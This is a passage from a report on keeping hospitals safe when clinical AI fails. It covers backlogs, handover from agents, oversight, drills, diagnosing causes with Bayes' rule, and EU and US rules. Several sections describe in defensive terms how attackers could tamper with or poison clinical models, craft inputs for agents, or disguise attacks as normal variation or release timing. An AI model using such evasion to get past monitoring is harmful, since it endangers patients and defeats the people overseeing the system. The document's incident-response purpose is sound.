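Cutting capacity from 200 readings a day to 170 is a 15% reduction, but it would make recovery more than four times as long. A manager who sees 40 unused readings a day may still want to cut staff.

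The AI could also help with the backlog. If it clears 60% of the 600 waiting scans, as it does on a normal day, 240 remain and the radiologists need only six days to read them. The hospital can use the AI this way after a power failure, but not after finding that it was missing tumours.

Real services may face similar gaps. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%. A service that cut its reading staff by the same proportion would need 79% more reading capacity if the AI stopped.

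Which patients are in the queue matters more than the number of scans. Radiologists should read urgent scans first, but the hospital may have relied on the AI to identify them. It therefore needs another way to set priorities, such as asking the referring doctor to mark suspected strokes.

### Information about what the AI has done

Suppose a scan-reading AI fails at noon, after clearing 120 of the morning's 200 scans. If nobody has a list of those 120, the radiologists must either read all 200 or risk leaving some unread. Even with a list, if the fault began at ten o'clock, they must reread everything the AI cleared from then on. A useful handover therefore records what the AI has finished, what is still waiting, and when its output was last known to be reliable.

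Handover from an agent has to cover more than handover from a system that only advises, because the agent also acts. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* concludes that clinicians may need to know an agent's current state, the actions it has taken, its intended next steps and the conditions for stopping it. For example, a nurse taking over from an agent that manages medication has to know whether it has already ordered tonight's dose, or the patient may receive the dose twice. As in the warfarin example, someone also has to accept responsibility for each unfinished task.

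The handover should be short enough to read in the time available, and staff must be able to see it when the AI is down.

### Four conditions for oversight

A commentary from Duke Health in North Carolina and Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, gives four conditions for a clinician's involvement to protect patients. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes them. The clinician must understand the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge its recommendations, and be able to intervene in practice. According to the commentary, hospitals have to build these conditions into the way they buy, run and retire AI instead of relying on individuals to be vigilant.

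A doctor who has to sign 30 AI-drafted discharge letters in an hour has two minutes for each. That is too little time to compare each letter with the patient's record, even if the doctor understands the software perfectly and has full authority to correct it. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* points out that a signature documents that a review took place but not that the reviewer could have stopped an error. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes how an organization can leave a professional responsible for a text without giving them the means to verify it.

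Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Who's really in the loop?* and call human oversight of healthcare AI more symbolic than protective, partly because clinicians work under constraints that keep them from properly questioning its output. This is too sweeping to apply to every use of AI, since a radiologist who reads every scan anyway can easily overrule a stroke classifier. The criticism does fit systems that a hospital bought to save the time checking would take.

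The conditions from Duke and Erasmus MC apply to supervising a working system, so meeting them does not guarantee that a clinician can take over its work. A radiologist might know how the AI fails and have the authority to switch it off, yet be unable to read 400 scans a day. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds the requirement that clinicians be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable.

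### Flight rules for clinical AI

Pilots had to learn to take over from automation decades before doctors did. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by eye doctors and Lufthansa flight safety staff, describes the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco. The pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control the plane's speed and did not realize they had set it up incorrectly. The plane became too slow to stay in the air. The pilots had working controls, but they did not notice the problem in time.

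Ong and colleagues make five proposals:

- Hospitals should measure how well clinicians perform without AI and require a minimum amount of unaided practice.
- Trainees should learn basic skills before they get access to AI, because someone who never learned a skill cannot fall back on it.
- Clinicians should learn how AI works in general and what its limits are.
- Teams should train in simulations where the AI fails, and departments that use AI routinely should have unannounced breaks from it.
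- Clinicians should understand the system they use well enough to know when to disengage it.

The last proposal comes from a rule for pilots. A pilot who no longer understands what the automation is doing reduces it step by step, or switches it off, until the situation is clear again. A clinician could likewise start by turning off an infusion pump's automatic dose changes.

The comparison with aviation holds best for skills that people rarely use but must be able to use without delay. Pilots fly by hand on quiet routine flights to stay in practice, and the European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. An anaesthetist who supervises a closed-loop device has a similar job, with one patient and a few vital signs to watch and little time to react.

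The comparison with aviation is weaker for a radiology department. A cockpit crew still has only one aircraft to fly when automation fails, whereas radiologists' workload more than doubles when their AI stops. An airline can also ground its planes, but stroke patients will still need scans. Simulator training would not solve either problem.

Feedback also differs, because a pilot who flies badly by hand usually sees the result within seconds, while a radiologist may learn of a missed cancer years later or never. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that patients vary more than aircraft and that aviation has better-funded central oversight. They also point out that automatic landing systems have standard alerts and certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and that language models generally lack both.

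### Making the fallback credible

A hospital can test whether its staff can take over from an AI system before they have to. For example, a radiology department could run a two-hour drill on a weekday morning in which the AI continues to read scans but the software hides its results from the radiologists. An independent team watches the hidden results and intervenes if the AI flags an urgent scan that nobody has read. The drill measures how long staff take to notice that the results are missing, how soon they read the urgent scans, and how many scans are waiting at the end. Afterwards, the department compares the hidden results with the radiologists' reports and corrects any misses.

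Some drills should take place at night or on a weekend, when only one radiologist may be on duty. Drills also improve the estimates used in the stopping rule for the harm from the fallback and from the switch itself.

Measuring individual skill takes more data than a drill can supply. To have the usual 80% chance of picking up a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before and 820 after. Few doctors perform that many without AI in a reasonable time. The hospital can instead monitor the whole department or test people on images with known answers. Ong and colleagues note that the UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease regularly tests its human graders, but that such testing is rare elsewhere in medicine.

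The department also needs people it can call in. In the example with 400 scans, two extra radiologists who each read 40 scans a day would cut the backlog after three days from 600 scans to 360, and the recovery time from 15 days to nine. They need working logins and familiarity with the hospital's software, so they should take part in the drills. If they work for a company that reads scans for many hospitals, they may be unavailable when the same AI fails at all of them.

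No study has yet shown that drills or a required minimum of practice without AI reduce harm when clinical AI fails. The case for them rests on experience in aviation, evidence that people rely too much on AI, and the lack of any alternative except an untested plan.

### The cost of keeping a skill

Practising without AI can harm patients if the AI makes doctors better at the task. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covered about 17,600 colonoscopies, and doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without. Suppose a unit performs 5,000 colonoscopies a year and does 500 of them without AI to keep its doctors in practice. If the AI caused the difference in detection, about 11 more patients a year would be left with undetected adenomas.

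If the AI fails for five working days a year, the unit will perform 100 colonoscopies without it. If its doctors have lost as much skill as the Polish results suggest, they will miss adenomas in six more patients. Practising without the AI would therefore lead to more missed adenomas than it prevented, even if it prevented the entire loss of skill. The unit could also postpone most of those colonoscopies for a week at little risk.

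This calculation leaves out the days when the AI is running but wrong. A doctor who can no longer recognize an adenoma without help cannot catch the ones the AI misses. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that some people may not care about lost skill if AI finds more cancer, while others will worry that an unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

For scans, a hospital can avoid most of the trade-off. The software shows the AI's result only after the radiologist has read the scan and recorded a conclusion. The patient benefits from both readings and the radiologist keeps practising, although the reading takes as long as it did before the AI. A hospital could do this for one scan in ten and keep most of the time the AI saves.

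Reading first is still not quite the same as working alone. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Some practice should therefore be done without visible AI support, as in the drill with hidden results.

Hospitals should prioritise training in skills that patients would need within minutes or hours, such as reading a stroke scan or adjusting noradrenaline by hand. Where the work can wait, postponing it may be safer than asking clinicians to do a task they rarely practise. If drills show that staff cannot take over a task that can't wait, the hospital should not let the AI perform it until drills show that another fallback, such as an older device mode or a transfer agreement, works.

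## What to do first when the cause is unknown

Suppose the sepsis score in the invented hospital usually raises about 40 alerts a day, and one morning staff find it has raised 80 in the past day. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because if alerts were independent, the daily number would rarely differ from the average by more than 13. Sicker patients, a laboratory change, a faulty data feed, a bad software update or an attack could each have doubled the alerts, and staff have to respond before they know which it was.

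### Five causes with the same symptom

An epidemic usually builds up more slowly than this. In the covid study by Wong and colleagues, alerts rose from 921 a day in the week of the first case to 1,504 a day five weeks later. A rush of admissions can increase alerts overnight, though, because new patients trigger them much more often. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 13.6% of the scores from a patient's first two hours in hospital reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% of later scores.

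Laboratory results can shift without any change in the patients. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* (Koerbin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a test for the antibiotic gentamicin. Australian laboratories had to stop using the test in May 2016 because its results were 15% to 20% too high. A revised test arrived in September, but a second recall followed in March 2017 because results were 20% too low. If a lactate test read 20% too high, a true value of 1.8 would appear as 2.2, and a model that treats values above 2 as a warning sign would overestimate the patient's risk.

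A broken data feed can look like a change in patients. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a music service, where a failed link between databases replaces some users' activity with zeros, so those users appear to have lost interest. In a hospital, an interface program that filled in missing blood pressures with a low default value would make patients appear to be in shock.

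Updates are another common cause. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* lists changes to data codes, terminologies and outside software modules among the usual reasons for too many or too few alerts. An attacker could also alter readings or lower the threshold, perhaps to bury real alerts among false ones.

Laboratories face the same problem when results suddenly change, and their habits are worth copying. According to *OASIS evaluation of the French laboratory diagnostic surveillance system*, technicians who see a spike in positive results first check their own quality controls, then ask other laboratories whether they see it too. It also helps to check which readings changed together. In *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data*, red and white cell counts fell at the same time at one hospital, which suggested a cause common to both tests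 rather than a bad reagent in one. Staff found a leak in the line that draws up the blood sample.

A laboratory can pass quality control and still be the source of an error. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* describes a wrong result that staff did not question for a week. The investigators ruled out a transmission error, a mishandled sample and a faulty analyser before they checked the test's settings and found that a unit conversion had failed.

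### Updating on two findings

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each cause after a new finding:

*P*(cause | finding) = *P*(finding | cause) × *P*(cause) / *P*(finding)

The last term, *P*(finding), is the sum of *P*(finding | cause) × *P*(cause) over all the causes. Suppose staff find that the extra alerts all come from one ward and that they began on the night the hospital installed a software release. The numbers below are invented, but a hospital could base its own on past incidents.

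| Cause | Starting probability | Chance of extra alerts on one ward only | Chance of a release that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed patients | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Laboratory change | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Faulty feed | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| Bad update | 24% | 5% | 90% |
| Attack | 1% | 20% | 5% |

A laboratory serves the whole hospital, so a change there would rarely show up on only one ward, whereas a ward often has its own monitors and interface. The hospital installs a release about once every 20 days, so the chance of a coincidence is 5%. For a faulty feed, the ward finding gives 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The five products add up to 0.223, so the new probability of a faulty feed is 0.18 / 0.223, or 81%.

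| Cause | Ward finding only | Release finding only | Both findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed patients | 11% | 5% | 6% |
| Laboratory change | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Faulty feed | 81% | 6% | 42% |
| Bad update | 5% | 85% | 51% |
| Attack | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

If staff know only about the ward, they should distrust its monitors, have nurses measure by hand and leave the score running elsewhere. If they know only about the release, the obvious response is to undo it, although that would not fix a broken monitor. If they know about both, the evidence is split nearly evenly between the two explanations.

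The calculation for both findings assumes that they are independent once the cause is known, which a phone call can check. If the hospital tried the release on that ward first, a bad update would almost certainly affect that ward alone. The 5% in the first table then becomes nearly 100%, and the probability of a bad update rises to 95%. If the release went to every ward at once, a fault in it would seldom affect only one. If that chance is 1%, a faulty feed is again the most likely explanation, at 71%.

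### Why most attack alarms are false

Suppose a hospital's detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs. If one input in 100,000 is an attack, 10 million inputs will include 100 attacks. The detector will catch 95 of them and raise 99,999 false alarms, so about 999 of every 1,000 alarms will be false.

At 2,000 inputs a day, the detector would raise 20 false alarms daily, while a real attack would occur about once every 50 days. Shutting down the service after every alarm would therefore keep it offline most of the time. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 inputs to about 1 in 100,000.

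A second detector can help if its errors are independent of the first's. If each detector catches 95% of attacks and has a 1% false alarm rate, each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 95. The first alarm raises the probability from 0.001% to 0.1%, the second to 8% and a third to 90%. Two programs that analyse the same file rarely make independent errors, so a different kind of evidence, such as a file hash that doesn't match or a login from an unknown computer, is better confirmation.

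### The first-action rule

The harm from a first step has two parts. One builds up while staff look for the cause, and the other remains because they cannot undo the step:

total harm = *h* × *T* + *u*

Here *h* is the harm per hour, *T* is the number of hours until staff find the cause, and *u* is the harm that remains. Staff don't know the cause yet, so *h* has to be low under every likely cause. A reversible step keeps *u* low, and preserving the evidence keeps *T* small. The first-action rule is therefore to prefer a step that is tolerable under every likely cause, that staff can undo, and that preserves evidence.

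For the doubled alerts, one such step is for a nurse to confirm temperature and blood pressure by hand before anyone acts on an alert. If this step does 1 unit of harm an hour, whatever the cause of the doubling, and staff need six hours to find that cause, the total harm is 6 units.

The alternative is to undo the software release at once. Suppose this reduces the harm to zero if the release is to blame. If it is not, the false alerts continue at 2 units an hour, or 12 over six hours. Undoing the release is then better if the probability of a bad update is above 50%. But if staff overwrite the new version and its logs, the search might take 24 hours and leave 5 units of lasting harm, for a total of 53. Undoing the release would then be better only if the probability is above 89%. Based on the release finding alone, the probability was 85%, so undoing the release is better only if someone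 first saves a copy of the new version and its logs.

Acting on the most probable cause can be a mistake even when the probabilities are accurate, because some errors do far more harm than others. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) tested this in a simulated oilfield with 15 instruments, using software that attributed each odd reading to a failing sensor, the weather or an attacker. When the alarm sounded, the software identified attacks correctly only 42% of the time, because early signs of an attack resembled a fault. Six hours later it was right 73% of the time.

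| Policy after an alarm | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Act on the most probable cause | 8.80 |
| Treat every alarm as an attack | 4.28 |
| Choose the action with the lowest expected cost | 3.74 |
| The same, with the option of asking an analyst | 3.18 |
| The same, after waiting six hours | 2.56 |

The study tested 144 variations of its invented costs, and in 134 of them the lowest-cost policy included the option of asking an analyst. However, the study assumed that waiting does no harm. It estimated that deciding at once becomes better if an ongoing attack does even 0.4% to 0.8% of its full damage per hour. In a hospital, waiting is therefore acceptable only if a safe first step is already protecting patients.

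### A scan reader and an insulin controller

If an AI system clears normal scans without a radiologist, staff can hold its automatic decisions. The AI still analyses each scan but clears nothing until a radiologist has read the image. This is acceptable whether the cause is drift, a scanner fault, an altered scan or a tampered model, because a person reads every scan. Staff can lift the hold at any time, and investigators can use the AI's continuing output as evidence. Staff can also keep its urgent flags, since a false flag takes a radiologist a few minutes to check.

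Holding the decisions creates a backlog. In the earlier example with 400 scans a day, a six-hour hold would add about 50 scans to the queue, and radiologists would need just over a day to catch up. The hold is unacceptable if nobody is on duty to read urgent scans. If an intruder is using the software to reach other systems, the hold is not enough, and staff should disconnect the software from the network.

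Stopping an insulin pump does not satisfy the rule. It is dangerous because the patient needs insulin whether the readings are wrong, the algorithm has changed or someone has tampered with the pump. Restarting the pump also doesn't immediately reverse ketoacidosis that has already begun.

Returning to the preset rate is tolerable under most of these causes. The patient can switch automatic control back on later, and the pump's log stays intact. The patient should do a fingertip blood test at the same time, because the preset rate is unsafe if glucose is already low and useless if the tube is blocked. If an intruder may have changed the preset rate, the patient needs an insulin pen or another pump.

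### Responses by threat

Once staff have a leading explanation, they can move from the holding step to a specific response. The table gives the usual pattern for each threat.

| Threat | Speed of onset | Typical signal | First response | Response that makes things worse | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Months or years, or overnight after an equipment change | Inputs or alert numbers shift for many patients | Warn users and review recent changes | Returning to an older model | The threshold or model passes tests on current local data |
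| Sensor fault | Seconds to days | One device's readings freeze, jump or disagree with another measurement | Measure another way and put the device in its preset mode | Holding a setting based on the false readings | The sensor agrees with an independent measurement |
| Crafted input | Immediate, often in a single case | A confident output contradicts what a clinician sees | Quarantine the case and suspend any agent that read it | Asking the same model to check itself | Staff have blocked the source and reviewed the agent's actions |
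| Poisoned or tampered model | Hidden, often for months | Errors in one patient group, or a file hash that does not match | Freeze updates and deletions, and restrict use of the output | Retraining on the same data | A version from before the tampering passes tests for each group |
| Ransomware or outage | Minutes to hours | Many systems fail together | Isolate parts of the network, keep bedside devices running and use paper | Switching off bedside devices remotely | The network is clean, the model file is intact and recent data are complete |

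An action that is right for one cause can be harmful for another. Retraining may correct drift, but if an attacker has poisoned the training data, it builds the false labels into the next model.

### When two threats combine

Missing data after an outage can look like drift. Suppose 60% of patients normally have a recent white cell count in the record, but none do during a nine-day outage. A drift test with a 14-day window covering the outage would show the share falling to about 21%, because only five of the 14 days contain results. If the hospital responded by retraining on those two weeks, the model would learn patterns caused by the outage.

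The gap can also make sick patients look healthy. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* warns that a reassured clinician may then delay the tests that would correct the prediction.

Real changes in the patient population can occur at the same time, for instance when a hospital admits people whose treatment the outage delayed. Leest and colleagues show how misleading it can be to assume a single explanation in such cases. They estimated a model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, without using recent outcomes. The table shows the average error of three methods, each with a different assumption about what had changed.

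| What had really changed | Assume nothing changed | Assume the population changed | Assume the data feed changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data feed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right. When both things had changed, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had.

The researchers suggest reproducing the known fault on older data whose outcomes are available, while giving more weight to the kinds of cases that are now common. A hospital could take last month's complete records, delete the values that the outage removed and run the model again. If alerts change by as much as they actually did, the missing values are enough to explain the change. If they change by much less, staff should look for a second cause. In most of the researchers' tests, reproducing both the fault and the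 new mix of cases gave the smallest errors, but the researchers assumed that someone had already identified the fault.

An attacker can also disguise an attack as normal variation. Aljumaily and colleagues' oilfield simulation included an attacker who knew the physical relationships the software checked and altered seven readings so they remained consistent with each other. The software detected an anomaly in 45% of these episodes but almost never classified it as an attack.

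An attacker can also disguise an attack by timing it to coincide with a release. In the Bayes example with both findings, the probability of an attack was 0.5%, partly because an attack would coincide with a release only 5% of the time. If the attacker knew the release date and chose that night on purpose, the 5% would become 100% and the probability of an attack would rise to about 9%. Evidence that an attacker can arrange should therefore count for less than evidence the attacker can't influence, such as a blood pressure that a nurse takes by hand.

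### Attributing a fall in performance

A change in the data does not by itself show that performance has fallen. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), data at two outside sites differed greatly from the original site's, but the model's performance at classifying tumours fell substantially at only one. *Validation is not enough* found the reverse, with performance declines linked to changes in workflow without a large change in patients. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposes separate control charts for each input and for the model's errors, so that staff can see which have changed.

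Even good software often cannot determine the cause of a change from a single stream of readings. Klymenko (2026) proves this for industrial sensors in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*. A reading is the true value plus the instrument's bias plus noise. If a glucose reading rises by 60, either the true level or the bias may have risen by 60, and the data would be identical. A known limit on how fast the true value can change rules out a real change only when the reading changes faster than that limit.

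In Klymenko's simulations, software with one data stream identified the instrument as the cause of only 2 of the 207 slow sensor drifts that it detected. When it also had an independent measurement of how fast the true value was changing, it identified the cause correctly for 198 of 213. Across all faults, it was correct 91.2% of the time with one stream and 99.0% with two. On recorded industrial signals, it was correct 84.5% of the time with one stream.

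Other methods divide a fall in performance among several causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose that older patients alone would lower a model's accuracy by 2 points, a new laboratory test alone by 4, and both together by 10. The older patients account for 2 points of the loss if they are counted first and 6 if they are counted after the new test, so their share is the average, 4. By the same method, the new test's share is 6, and the two shares add up to the whole loss.

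Zhang and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained in the US Midwest and tested in the South. They had deliberately underrepresented older patients in the training data, so they knew that age was one cause of the drop in performance. The method attributed 29.5% of the drop to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the drop shrank by 36.6%. But the method needs a correct map of which variables influence which, and a different map can produce a different explanation for the same drop. Zhang and colleagues call their work a proof of concept.

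In medical imaging, the results are less certain. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, tested an attribution method on a model that outlines brain lesions in multiple sclerosis, using scans from 53 patients. When they changed which expert had drawn the reference outlines, the method attributed 7.4% of lost performance to the outlines and 1.6% to the scans. When they changed the imaging centre, it attributed 6.5% to the scans and 2.6% to the outlines. On average, the method attributed more of the loss to the correct cause, but the standard deviations were 6 to 9 percentage points, so a single comparison could easily identify the wrong one.

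*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the most convincing medical example. Its method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sizeable group of patients has lost a lot of accuracy, then looks for variables that could explain the loss. When the researchers moved a readmission prediction model from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation, and the researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the part of the loss due to changed inputs was no longer statistically significant.

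SHIFT can still miss harmful changes. In simulations with 8,000 patients from each site, it detected a harmful change in how inputs relate to outcomes 56% of the time, and a harmful change in the inputs 94% of the time. The MMD test detected these changes 6% and 46% of the time.

Some methods return a list of possible causes instead of one answer, which suits an investigation better. *Distribution-free root cause analysis* (2026) tested this on five streams of handwritten-digit images, in which one stream deteriorated slightly and the others later deteriorated more. The list included the true source, but a different stream had the highest score, so returning only the top result would have identified the wrong stream.

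Repairing a known cause may not help much. In a simulated case with several faults at once, Leest and colleagues found that a failed database link affected a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have helped little. A wrongly coded payment method mattered more. Their method missed one sharp fall in performance, and nobody established its cause.

Most of these methods need patient outcomes from after the change, so they cannot guide the first hours of an incident. Ansari, Baur and Admon warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) that even later, those outcomes can mislead if treatment prompted by the model has changed them.

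A suspected bad update is easier to investigate. *TRACE* (2026) separates the effect of changed data from the effect of replacing the model, and its score correlated strongly with the real loss on synthetic data and image benchmarks. A hospital can do a simpler check within an hour by running the old and new versions of the whole scoring software on the same saved inputs from before the alerts doubled. If the scores and alerts match, the new software is probably not the cause, and staff can next check the feed, the laboratory and the patients.

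## Who may stop a system and when it may restart

Running the old and new software on the same inputs takes about an hour, and staff may have to pause the sepsis score before they have the result. A clinical AI committee made the decision to pause at Michigan in 2020, but a hospital also needs someone who can make it overnight. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), which draws on discussions with health system leaders, developers and regulators, reports that hospitals often lack clear accountability for individual AI tools.

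### Who can see what

Five parties might stop a clinical AI system, and each sees a different part of the problem.

| Who | What they see | What they tend to miss | What may sway them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinician | One patient, immediately | Patterns across patients | The wish to continue treatment, or to be rid of false alerts |
| Hospital safety officer | Incident reports from every ward | Errors nobody reported | Pressure to act after one bad case |
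| Security team | Logins, network traffic and altered files | How patients are doing | The wish to contain an intruder quickly |
| Vendor | The model, and problems at other hospitals | Local patients and habits | Lost income and reputation if the system stops |
| Regulator | Reports from many hospitals and companies | Recent events | The need for evidence that would survive a legal challenge |

These aims can conflict even when everyone acts reasonably. In the 2021 attack on Elekta, cutting Yale off from the vendor's cloud kept malware away from the hospital but left cancer patients without treatment. A regulator usually learns of a problem too late to settle such a conflict. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA.

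Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm in hospitals. But Joyce and colleagues point out that clinical AI is largely invisible to them, so they may report a late diagnosis without knowing that software had ranked the case as low risk.

### The responsibility vacuum

Justifying a decision to stop a system requires evidence that something is wrong, and often nobody is responsible for collecting it. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people for 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten worked in clinical informatics, which deals with hospitals' clinical data and software. Five were legal or ethics experts, three were clinicians and three were computer scientists. All but two were based in the United States.

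Nearly all participants knew that models get worse over time, and most could describe a failure. But staff had almost always discovered these failures by chance or through informal checks. One participant had worked in a hospital IT department where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed the data made no sense. That system was not an AI model, but a model could have been using its results.

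Participants tended to assign the monitoring to someone else. A computer scientist thought it was not a machine-learning researcher's job and that IT departments were too burdened with old software to do it. A legal expert compared relying on the physician to sending a whole soccer team off the field except the goalkeeper. Another participant said a nurse might see a tool fail for one patient from a small group, a colleague might have seen the same failure a year earlier, and nobody would connect the two cases.

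Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals benefit from not knowing about failures, because it is harder to hold them liable for harm they never detected. Their interviews support a weaker claim, that people knew about the risks but gave them low priority because they feared being left behind. The researchers did not examine how any hospital had made its decisions. The sample was small and academic, and its job categories do not include security staff or vendors, so the study cannot show how those groups see their responsibilities.

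One participant proposed copying the rules for US hospital laboratories. Each laboratory has a named director who is responsible for checking tests locally, even if the FDA has approved them. The director can delegate the work but remains the single point of contact. Joyce and colleagues similarly recommend an inventory that records who is accountable for each AI tool. They also want a governance team to oversee the people who deploy the tool, ideally with nobody in both groups. This separation matters for stopping a system because a doctor who spent two years persuading colleagues to adopt a tool may be slow to switch it off.

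### The stop button in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of organizations that use high-risk AI systems, including hospitals. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to believe that the system endangers patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues write in *The EU AI Act* (2026) that most clinical AI tools count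 as high-risk and that breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as the triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that need an outside assessment under other EU laws, which include many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. An insulin controller therefore falls under the later date, and until then the EU's medical device law continues to govern its safety. The delay may help hospitals, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act in a survey cited by Dennstädt and colleagues.

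The Act requires a safe state but does not define one for any particular device, and it does not require a hospital to show that anyone can take over the work. The duty to suspend use suits a sepsis score better than an insulin controller, where only the automatic dosing should stop. The developer and the hospital have to work that out for themselves.

### What US rules leave to hospitals

US device law places most of its cybersecurity duties on manufacturers. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, supply updates and provide a list of software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance also recommends that manufacturers design devices to protect critical functions during an attack and specify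 what the devices can still do without a network. This information helps in choosing a fallback, but neither the law nor the guidance determines who in a hospital may disconnect a device.

In January 2025, the FDA issued for comment draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe how they will monitor performance after sale, and it covers both data poisoning and drift. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers.

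The FDA relaxed its policy on decision-support software on 6 January 2026. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) expect many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses to reach clinics without the FDA review they would probably have needed before. Their article is an opinion piece and does not count the affected tools. If a tool is not legally a device, section 524B does not apply to it, the device rules do not require its developer to report injuries, and the FDA cannot order a device recall. In practice, the decision to stop it then falls mainly to the hospital and the vendor.

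Goodman and Morgan also worry about agents that work alone while a doctor monitors them and takes over difficult cases. They compare the doctor to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student appears at the office. If the agent fails to recognize a difficult case, the doctor never sees it and has no reason to stop the agent. A hospital should therefore have someone check a random sample of the cases that the agent did not pass to the doctor.

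### The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guides

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry coalition, has tried to fill some of these gaps. Its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide*, published in April 2026, sorts AI systems into four levels according to the harm a failure could cause.

| Impact level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Little or no effect on safety or finances | Email autocomplete |
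| Medium | People review every output and keep full control | Decision support where clinicians decide |
| High | The AI substantially influences important decisions | Recommended drug doses, triage |
| Critical | A failure could kill, or disrupt the whole organization | Insulin pumps and ventilators under AI control |

These levels help a hospital decide how thoroughly to vet a product, but not whether to switch it off. A ventilator is at the critical level because a patient can die if it stops working, and that is also true when staff switch it off.

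For incidents, the April guide recommends a safe mode or another fallback for critical functions, and suspension if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of continued operation. It also describes increasingly strict responses: limiting the rate of requests, restricting inputs and outputs, reducing what the system can do, and shutting it down. Hospitals should have a plan for continuing care at each step. This sequence suits an attack on a chatbot, but limiting the rate of requests does nothing about drift, and a frozen glucose sensor requires an immediate change of mode.

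The guide says vendors should document how to return a model to a known-good version, and hospitals should briefly revalidate that version under current conditions. It suggests that contracts should require vendors to report incidents within 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity, although its chapter on contracts gives 24 to 48 hours as an example for security incidents.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), which followed in June, sets a limit of 72 hours for compromised or poisoned models. Software that clears 240 scans a day would clear about 20 in two hours and 720 in 72 hours. When a system can harm patients quickly, hospitals should negotiate for the two-hour limit, although even that is too long for a faulty insulin controller.

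The June guide comes closer to matching responses to threats. Its incident template has separate categories for model failure, deliberate manipulation, data poisoning, privacy breaches, unauthorized actions by agents and compromised suppliers. However, the hospital has to fill in the response for each one, and sensor faults have no category of their own. The guide is more specific about agents. Staff should be able to interrupt a sequence of actions, hold the rest for review and save the agent's state for investigators.

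The guide also proposes that when clinical and security staff disagree, patient safety comes first, and a system with an unresolved security risk that could endanger patients is ruled out whatever its clinical benefit. Applied strictly, ruling out such systems can conflict with putting patient safety first. If an insulin controller has a security flaw that is hard to exploit, stopping it may put the patient at greater risk than the flaw does. The guide also says that weighing benefits against risks can help resolve such conflicts, and hospitals should give that advice priority.

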